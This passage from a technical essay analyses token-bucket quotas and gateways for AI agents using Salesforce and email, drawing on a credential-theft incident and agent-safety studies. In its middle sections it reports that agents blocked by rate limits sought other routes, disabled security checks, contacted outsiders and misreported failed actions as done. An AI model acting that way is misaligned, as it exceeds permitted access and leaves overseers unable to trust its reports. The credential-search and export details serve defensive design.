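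Salesforce limits the volume of bulk exports, but the limit is too high to protect a customer's data. An older edition of Salesforce's documentation gives the limit for its newer bulk API, which the attacker used, as 1 terabyte of results in any 24 hours, or 100 million cases at 10 kilobytes each.

### Charging for what a call affects

The gateway can take tokens according to how many records a call touches, as EC2's resource buckets do for servers. An EC2 request to launch servers has to pass both a request bucket and a resource bucket.

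According to AWS, the request bucket for launching servers holds 5 tokens and refills at 2 a second. The resource bucket holds 1,000 and also refills at 2 a second. A customer with full buckets can launch 1,000 servers with one request or with four requests for 250 each. Either way, this empties the resource bucket, and the customer can then launch two servers a second, however it divides them among requests.

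In an hour, the request bucket passes up to 5 + 7,200 = 7,205 requests. If each were for 1,000 servers, that would be about 7.2 million servers, but the second bucket, which limits resources, allows at most 1,000 + 7,200 = 8,200.

EC2 also has a smaller request bucket for certain broad reads. A request that lists resources normally draws on a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 20 a second. For some types of list, a request with neither a filter nor a page size draws on a bucket of 50 that refills at 10 a second. AWS does this to encourage requests that put less load on its servers, but a company could do the same for security, because a thief would run the same broad queries.

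A launch request states how many servers it wants, so EC2 can charge for them in advance. A Salesforce query often doesn't say how many records it will return. The gateway can then charge the rest afterwards:

1. If the bucket holds at least one token, the gateway takes one and forwards the query. Otherwise it refuses.
2. When the reply comes back, the gateway counts the records and works out the full price, at one token for every 20 records, rounded up.
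3. It takes the rest of the price from the bucket, even if this leaves the number of tokens below zero.
4. It refuses further queries until the refill has repaid the debt and the bucket holds one token again.

Under the finance department's quota, a reply with 2,000 records costs 100 tokens. That would take a full bucket down to −70. Because the bucket refills at two tokens a minute, the next query would have to wait 35.5 minutes, and the one after that another 50 minutes.

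The table shows the most that a thief could read through this quota at 2,000 records a query, sending one query at a time.

| Time | One token per call | One token per 20 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300,000 records | 4,000 records |
| 24 hours | 5,820,000 records | 60,000 records |
| 7 days | 40,380,000 records | 404,000 records |

The usual ceiling needs a small correction to allow for the debt. Let *k* be the number of records per token and *c* the price of the largest possible reply. A query can pass when the bucket holds a single token, so the debt can reach *c* − 1. The records read in time *t* are therefore at most

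*k* × (*b* + *r* × *t* + *c* − 1).

For the finance department's first hour, that is 20 × (30 + 120 + 99) = 4,980 records. The thief in the table gets only 4,000 because the third query isn't due until 85.5 minutes have passed.

As with Databricks' limits, simultaneous calls can exceed this ceiling. If a thief sends 30 queries at the same moment, the bucket admits each one for a single token, and together they expose 60,000 records. The bucket is then nearly 3,000 tokens below zero, and the finance department's agents must wait more than a day before they can read Salesforce again.

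When a reply has a known maximum size, it is better to reserve the tokens for it beforehand, as with the accounting agent's budget. The gateway can add Salesforce's batch-size setting to every query, ask for 200 records at a time and reserve ten tokens. An agent that looks up one invoice gets nine tokens back within a second or so. Salesforce doesn't guarantee that a reply will match the requested size, so the gateway still has to count the records and deduct more tokens for any excess.

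Each reply also passes through the gateway before it reaches the agent, so the gateway could withhold one that is far too big. Letting the reply through and deducting tokens for it afterwards makes more sense when large replies are sometimes legitimate.

Token debt does almost nothing to stop a bulk export. Exporting a million cases would use 50,000 tokens, which would take more than 17 days to refill, but the thief would already have the data and wouldn't need to come back. The gateway should count the records before it lets the job start. According to Salesforce's *Bulk Queries*, the newer bulk API can't do counts, so the gateway has to run an ordinary query first. The attacker in Cloudflare's account ran such a count one second before the export. Departments whose agents never need bulk exports are better off without access to them.

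The limit also slows legitimate work. A finance agent that has to read 10,000 invoices for a quarterly report needs 500 tokens, which takes nearly four hours. Someone would have to approve a larger quota for that task. The gateway could also deduct tokens only for records that the department's agents haven't read that day, much as the virus throttle slowed only connections to new machines. An agent that kept rereading the same 50 invoices would then use tokens only the first time, so the ordinary bucket would still be needed to limit loops.

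### A patient thief and a valuable record

Slowing a data theft is useful if someone is monitoring for it. Google has described thefts by another group, which persuaded employees by phone to connect a modified version of a Salesforce export tool. Anvilogic's *UNC6040 Campaign Exploits Salesforce Data Loader in Voice Phishing Attacks* quotes two of Google's cases. In one, the thief exported the data in small pieces and had about 10 percent of it when the victim noticed and revoked the access. In the other, the thief ran many small test queries and then switched to exporting whole tables.

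The first of those cases is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the quotation doesn't explain how the victim noticed. Detection also came too late to save the other 10 percent. A similar attack hit Google's own Salesforce account in June 2025. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the thief had access for only "a small window of time" but still took data, mostly the names and contact details of small businesses.

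More than a week passed between the first login to Cloudflare's account and the day Salesloft revoked the credentials. Even the quota in the table that deducts tokens for each record would have allowed about 400,000 records in a week. A thief using only a tenth of the refill rate could have read about 40,000 in that time with little risk of emptying the bucket, and a medium-sized company may have no more support cases than that.

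A thief with credentials for many companies has even less reason to hurry. One of the programs that Larsen and colleagues traced to the attackers identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests that they had automated the theft across victims. If 700 companies each limited the thief to 2,400 records an hour, the thief could still collect 1.68 million an hour by reading from all of them at once, and each company would see only its own 2,400.

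Some records are also worth far more to an attacker than others. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attackers mainly wanted credentials, and searched the stolen data for AWS access keys, passwords and keys to Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support tickets. Cloudflare searched the text stolen from it and found 104 keys to its own API. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

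The attacker exported every case, presumably because it didn't know which ones contained keys. But a thief with the same access could search the Salesforce records for strings such as "AKIA", which marks an AWS key, as Larsen and colleagues advise victims to do. A search that found 104 keys in 104 different cases could return them all in one reply, for six tokens. A single working key could be enough to get into another system.

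No practical quota prevents this. The company can make the records less valuable by scanning new tickets for keys and passwords and removing any it finds before storing the tickets. It could also require more than the example of one token per 20 records for cases that staff or a scanner have marked as sensitive, but any limit that lets a legitimate agent read one such case also lets a thief read it.

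### Making a stolen credential less useful

The most effective measures against stolen credentials belong in Salesforce and at the connected product's vendor, where they apply even to requests that bypass the customer's gateway.

The simplest safeguard is to give the credential fewer permissions. The credential stolen from Drift let the attacker list the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, count its users and read its support cases. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which probably required permission only to create cases and read the ones Drift had created. The bulk export would then have returned only those cases. Cloudflare now recommends that companies check every outside product for access it doesn't need.

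Salesforce can also reject a credential used from an unapproved network address. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen Drift credential on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta sells login software and benefits from this account, but the mechanism is simple and the attempts matched the attack indicators Google had published. Salesloft confirms that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known list of addresses.

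The list of allowed addresses has to be narrow. One of the two addresses in Cloudflare's timeline belonged to AWS, where Drift ran, so a rule that allowed all AWS addresses would have let the attacker in. The export came from another hosting company, DigitalOcean. Okta also notes that many software vendors don't offer such restrictions.

In October 2025, attackers did the same thing with credentials from Gainsight, another product that connects to Salesforce. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that Okta used Gainsight too and again lost nothing. It also recommends tying each credential to the program that received it. The program has to prove with its own secret key that it is the rightful holder, so a copied credential doesn't work on a thief's computer.

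Both measures could have failed if the attackers had sent their requests from Drift's own AWS environment, which they had already accessed. The network address would have been right, and they might have been able to use the secret key as well. But they would have had to stay in Salesloft's systems, which would have given Salesloft a better chance of catching them.

Revoking credentials ends access completely, but someone has to know it is needed. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's credentials on 20 August, three days after the export of Cloudflare's data, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Customers had set up the keys for some other connections themselves, and Salesloft told them to revoke those keys with the connected product's vendor.

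An alert would have had to come early for a person to stop the export. On 17 August, the attacker logged in from the new address at 11:11:23 and finished the export less than four minutes later. A person alerted to the unfamiliar login would hardly have had time to read the message and work out how to cut off access. Only an automatic rule could have acted in time, such as one that suspends a credential when it is used to start a bulk export from an unknown address. An alert about the first login, on 12 August, would have left more than four days to respond.

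Cloudflare has since begun replacing the credentials of its connected products every week. The attacker took four and a half days to get from first login to export, so a weekly replacement would have had about a two-in-three chance of happening during that time. The replacement would have helped only if the attacker could no longer get into Drift's systems to fetch the new credential. An attacker who expects weekly replacements can also skip most of the preparation and start with the export.

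## What agents and colleagues do when a quota runs out

A patient thief can stay under a quota, but a busy department's agents will receive 429 responses during ordinary work. If an agent waits and tries again, its task is delayed only briefly. Some agents look for another way to finish the task, and a few of these workarounds are worse than the blocked call.

### Agents that look for another route

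In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and then introduced an ordinary error, such as a missing file or a web page that no longer existed, with no attacker involved. They tested seven kinds of error on five agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex, in 2,000 runs. In 1,297 of these, or 65 percent, the agent planned, attempted or carried out at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports to the user.

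The user asked for a summary of the data at a web address, and the site refused every request with a 429 response. Jha and colleagues counted the agent's actions or plans as unsafe in 165 of 180 runs (91.7 percent), the highest rate of all.

They ran this test 72 times with GPT-5, across four of the programs. They recorded 44 attempts to get round the limit, for example through a third-party site that fetches pages on request. They also recorded 24 cases in which an agent switched off the security checks on a web connection and 22 in which one contacted an outsider or prepared to. One agent searched the site until it found the owner's CV, took the email address from it and wrote to ask for the data. The email tool only simulated sending, so the owner never received the message.

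The 91.7 percent figure probably overstates the danger from agents behind a company's gateway. The study counts repeated retries, but not a single normal retry, as an attempt to get round the limit. An agent that keeps calling an empty token bucket is a nuisance, but its calls don't get through. The agents in the study could also reach most of the web, which gave them many other routes to try.

Du and colleagues repeated the 429 test with GPT-5.4, running each of 18 tasks once without a defence and once with RATION. Two of the undefended runs (11.1 percent) were unsafe, and none of the RATION runs were. The undefended rate is lower than in the original study partly because Du and colleagues counted only unsafe actions that succeeded, so a failed retry didn't count. The comparison is very small. If RATION had no effect, two unsafe runs among the 36 would both be undefended ones about one time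 in four.

More capable models may not solve the problem. Among the OpenAI models that Jha and colleagues compared, the more capable ones tried to get round remote limits more often. In a pilot of 80 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, covering four of the errors, they found unsafe behaviour in 53. It was more common when they set the agent to persist until it reached its goal.

For the sales agent, the other route could be Salesforce. If the email bucket is empty but the agent can also send email from Salesforce, the message still goes out and uses a token from the "sales, Salesforce" bucket, so the email quota no longer limits how many emails the agent sends. To prevent this, the gateway should take a token from one shared bucket whenever an agent calls a function that sends a message to a customer, whichever tool the function belongs to.

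Agents may also misreport what happened. In the 429 test, Codex with GPT-5 made false or unsupported claims 14 times in 18 runs. A sales agent that did the same could tell a salesperson that a renewal proposal had gone out when the gateway had refused the call to send it. The gateway's log lists every refused call, so the company can send that list to the salesperson instead of relying on the agent.

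### What a refusal should contain

OpenPort gives each kind of refusal its own fixed code. An agent that receives `agent.token_invalid` should stop until it has a new credential, and one that receives `agent.policy_denied` should tell an operator. Only `agent.rate_limited` means that the same call may succeed later, and Zhu and colleagues recommend adding a `Retry-After` value that gives the wait time. Without separate codes, an agent might keep retrying a forbidden call or give up on an email that it could have sent 30 seconds later.

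The sample response contains the message "Rate limit exceeded", which is enough for ordinary software but leaves a language model to guess what happened and what to do next. A fuller message for the sales agent might be: "The sales email quota is used up. The gateway did not send this message. Try again after 14:32. Do not send it by another route."

An agent that doesn't know whether a call took effect may send it twice or wrongly treat it as done. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from tool faults, includes cases in which a service briefly rejects changes and its response confirms that nothing happened. In one with a five-second fault, the service rejected two separate changes before the fault cleared, and the agent still finished the task safely.

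When a call breaks one of RATION's rules, the message also includes an instruction to continue with an action that satisfies the rule. That is good advice when an email has the wrong address, but it could be bad advice when a bucket is empty, because it might prompt the agent to look for another tool. Neither Du and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues compared different wordings of a 429 response, so the message above is a reasonable but untested guess.

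The sentence about other routes is only an instruction, like the one Yue's agent lost. It works reliably only if the agent has no credentials for those routes.

Waiting doesn't require a language model. Ordinary software between the model and the gateway can handle a 429 response as follows:

1. If the response gives a wait time, wait that long plus a short random delay.
2. If it doesn't, wait a random time of up to 30 seconds, and double that upper limit after each further refusal.
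3. Send the same request again under the same identifier, so that the gateway can recognise a duplicate.
4. After five failed retries, stop and report the unfinished work to a person.

The model receives only the final result, so it has no chance to improvise during the wait. When the responses give no wait times, the five waits total about eight minutes on average. Zhu and colleagues recommend the increasing random delays and the repeated identifier. They also recommend that agents check less often whether a draft has been approved, and that they store the list of available tools instead of requesting it before every call.

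A retry limit also makes a circuit breaker more accurate. An agent that follows these rules has at most six calls refused for each email, so it would have to fail on 17 emails to reach 100 refusals, while a looping agent reaches 100 in about two minutes.

A cap on the total number of steps in a task is much less selective. Jha and colleagues calculated that stopping every run after ten steps would have prevented 20 percent of the unsafe runs, but would also have cut short 10.6 percent of the successful runs that met no error. Stopping after three steps would have prevented 70 percent of the unsafe runs and cut short half of the successful runs.

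### Ten agents that retry at the same moment

A gateway can cause needless failures by giving every agent the same wait time. Suppose ten sales agents each have one email to send, the bucket is empty, and the gateway tells all ten to retry in 30 seconds. When they do, the bucket holds one token, so one email goes through and nine fail. If the gateway keeps giving the remaining agents the same wait, the ten emails take 55 retries, of which 45 fail. The gateway could instead give one agent a wait of 30 seconds, the next 60, and so on up to five minutes. The last email would go out at the same time as before, but no retry would fail. For this to work, the gateway has to reserve each token for the agent whose wait ends when that token becomes available.

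*Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) tested what programs can do on their own when they share somebody else's limit. The emulated programs shared a token bucket with a capacity of 100 and a refill rate of 80 a minute, and had no information about how long to wait. The usual method is exponential backoff, in which a program waits for a random time and the maximum wait doubles after each failure. It caused many needless 429 responses, because the delay depends only on a program's own failures and not on how busy the others are.

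The adaptive method gives each program its own small token bucket. The program sends a request only when it has a token, raises the bucket's refill rate after each success and roughly halves it after each 429 response. An assisted version also receives the number of requests the other programs have sent and the number of those programs that have had requests refused. The table compares both versions with exponential backoff for 800 requests.

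| Programs sharing the bucket | Adaptive: 429 responses | Adaptive: total time | Assisted: 429 responses | Assisted: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% fewer | 13% longer | 97% fewer | 20% longer |
| 27, from a real website's log | 70% fewer | 21% longer | 93% fewer | 28% longer |
| 100 | 91% fewer | 23% longer | 92% fewer | 12% longer |

The bucket starts with 100 tokens and gains 80 a minute, so 800 requests take at least 8.75 minutes however they are timed. Better timing can only reduce the number of failed requests. This matters more at a vendor's limit than at a company's own bucket, because Farkiani and colleagues note that most services count refused requests towards the quota, so a needless retry can delay the next success. The emulated programs weren't AI agents, and none of them tried to find a way around the limit.

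*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) coordinates agents through a shared proxy. It handles the limits that model providers set on language-model calls, not limits on business software. The team built it after running 11 coding agents at once on one account. Three of the agents failed with connection errors, although the provider could have served all 11 one after another. The proxy holds and retries failed requests, so the only effect on the agent is a slower reply.

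In simulations with ten or more agents, 73 to 100 percent of the agents failed without the proxy and at most 18 percent failed with it. Retrying was the most important part of the proxy. When Agyemang and colleagues switched it off in a simulation of the original incident, seven of the 11 agents failed.

However, the simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the results show that retrying is better than not retrying, but not how much the coordination adds when each agent already retries sensibly. In a test with real models running on local servers, all ten agents finished with or without the proxy, because those servers queue requests themselves.

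### One agent that empties the department's bucket

Retry rules can't protect a department from an agent that ignores them. They even put agents that follow the rules at a disadvantage, because those agents wait and so make fewer attempts.

Suppose ten agents share a bucket that refills at 60 calls a minute, and each normally needs five calls a minute, for a total of 50. Then one agent gets stuck in a loop, makes ten calls a second, and empties the bucket within seconds. The looping agent now attempts 600 calls a minute and the other nine attempt 45, but only 60 of those 645 calls go through. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, the looping agent gets about 56 calls a minute and the other nine share about four. If the loop made one call a second instead, the other nine would still get only about 26 of the 45 calls they need each minute.

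An attacker who controls one agent could deliberately use up a shared quota. Harmless searches would be enough to stop the finance department's agents at the end of a quarter, and no single search would look suspicious.

The people whose agents have stopped working will probably ask for a larger quota, and the many refusals in the log will seem to justify it. Doubling the refill rate to 120 a minute would give the looping agent 56 more calls a minute and the other nine agents about four more between them. Anyone considering a larger quota should first check which agent made the refused calls.

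The company can divide the 60 calls in several ways. In the table, the loop is assumed to make ten calls a second. In the rows about priority, three of the other nine agents do urgent work, such as fetching a record while a salesperson waits.

| Arrangement | Looping agent's calls a minute | Other nine agents' calls a minute (45 needed) | Most one agent can use when the rest are idle |
|---|---|---|---|
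| Shared bucket only | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Priority for urgent work, loop in routine work | 43 | 17 | 60 |
| Priority for urgent work, loop in urgent work | 58 or 59 | 1 or 2 | 60 |
| Shared bucket, with a cap of 15 for each agent | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Reserved share of 6 for each agent | 6 | 45 | 6 |

Reserved shares protect best against an agent stuck in a loop, but an agent with 60 records to update needs about ten minutes even if the other nine agents are idle.

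The cap of 15 is the largest that protects everyone from one looping agent. If *n* agents share a refill of *R* and each needs *d*, a cap *c* protects the rest from *k* looping agents as long as

*c* ≤ (*R* − (*n* − *k*) × *d*) / *k*.

With one looping agent, this gives (60 − 45) / 1 = 15. With two it gives 10, and with all ten, 6, which is the reserved share. A company that expects only one agent to fail at a time can cap each agent at two and a half times its reserved share. Faults that affect several agents at once, such as an out-of-date price list, are a reason to choose a lower cap. The cap also reduces the harm from the loop itself, because after the initial burst at most 15 wrong calls a minute get through instead of 56.

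Priority protects only urgent work, and only when the looping agent isn't itself urgent. The gateway can refuse routine calls whenever the bucket holds fewer than, say, 20 tokens, which leaves the last 20 and as much of the refill as necessary for urgent calls. If the looping agent is urgent, it shuts out all routine work. Agyemang and colleagues combine four levels of priority with a separate budget for each agent. An agent gets a warning at 85 percent of its budget, and at 100 percent the system saves its progress and stops it. A department could likewise combine priority with a cap for each agent, so that an urgent agent can go ahead of the others without using all the tokens.

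### Refusing a call or making it wait

Putting excess calls in a queue instead of returning 429 responses avoids the errors that prompt agents to try another route. This works well for reads as long as the wait is short. A search that takes five seconds longer is still useful, and running it late can't change any data.

A queued action can be out of date by the time it runs. If a discount ends at midnight and the sales agents have 40 emails about it in the queue at 23:45, a bucket that releases one every 30 seconds will send the last ten after midnight. Those ten customers receive an expired offer, even though the agents made no mistake. Similarly, a payment reminder can leave the queue after the customer has paid.

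How long a call waits depends on the refill rate. With 100 calls ahead of it, it waits 100 seconds at 60 calls a minute, but 50 minutes at the email bucket's rate. One looping agent can queue all 100 of those calls, so a shared queue needs a limit for each agent, just as a shared bucket does. A long wait can also cause duplicates. If the agent's software times out after a minute and sends the email again, both copies may be in the queue, and the customer gets two emails unless they carry the same identifier.

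A company should therefore refuse most changes when the bucket is empty and let reads wait for up to a few seconds. Some changes have to wait anyway, such as a large batch of record updates that somebody has approved for the night. For those, the gateway should do the following:

1. It gives each call an expiry time when it enters the queue, such as midnight for the discount emails, and deletes the call if it is still waiting then.
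2. It deletes an agent's waiting calls when somebody halts the agent or revokes its credential.
3. Just before making a change, it checks that the data is still as it was when the agent made the request.
4. If the data has changed, or the gateway can't check it, the gateway refuses the call and tells the agent why.

The third step is the same check that OpenPort offers for drafts. Refusing when a check is impossible has some experimental support. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) injected faults into agents' tool actions. Configurations that refuse when a safeguard fails blocked all 100 unauthorised effects, while those without that rule let all 100 through. The trials reused a small set of cases, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how often it would help.

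An email that an agent resends unchanged eight minutes after a refused call can be as out of date as one held in a queue. If the wait has lasted more than a minute or two, the agent should use one Salesforce token to reread the customer's record before it retries. If the record has changed, the agent should write a new email or send none.
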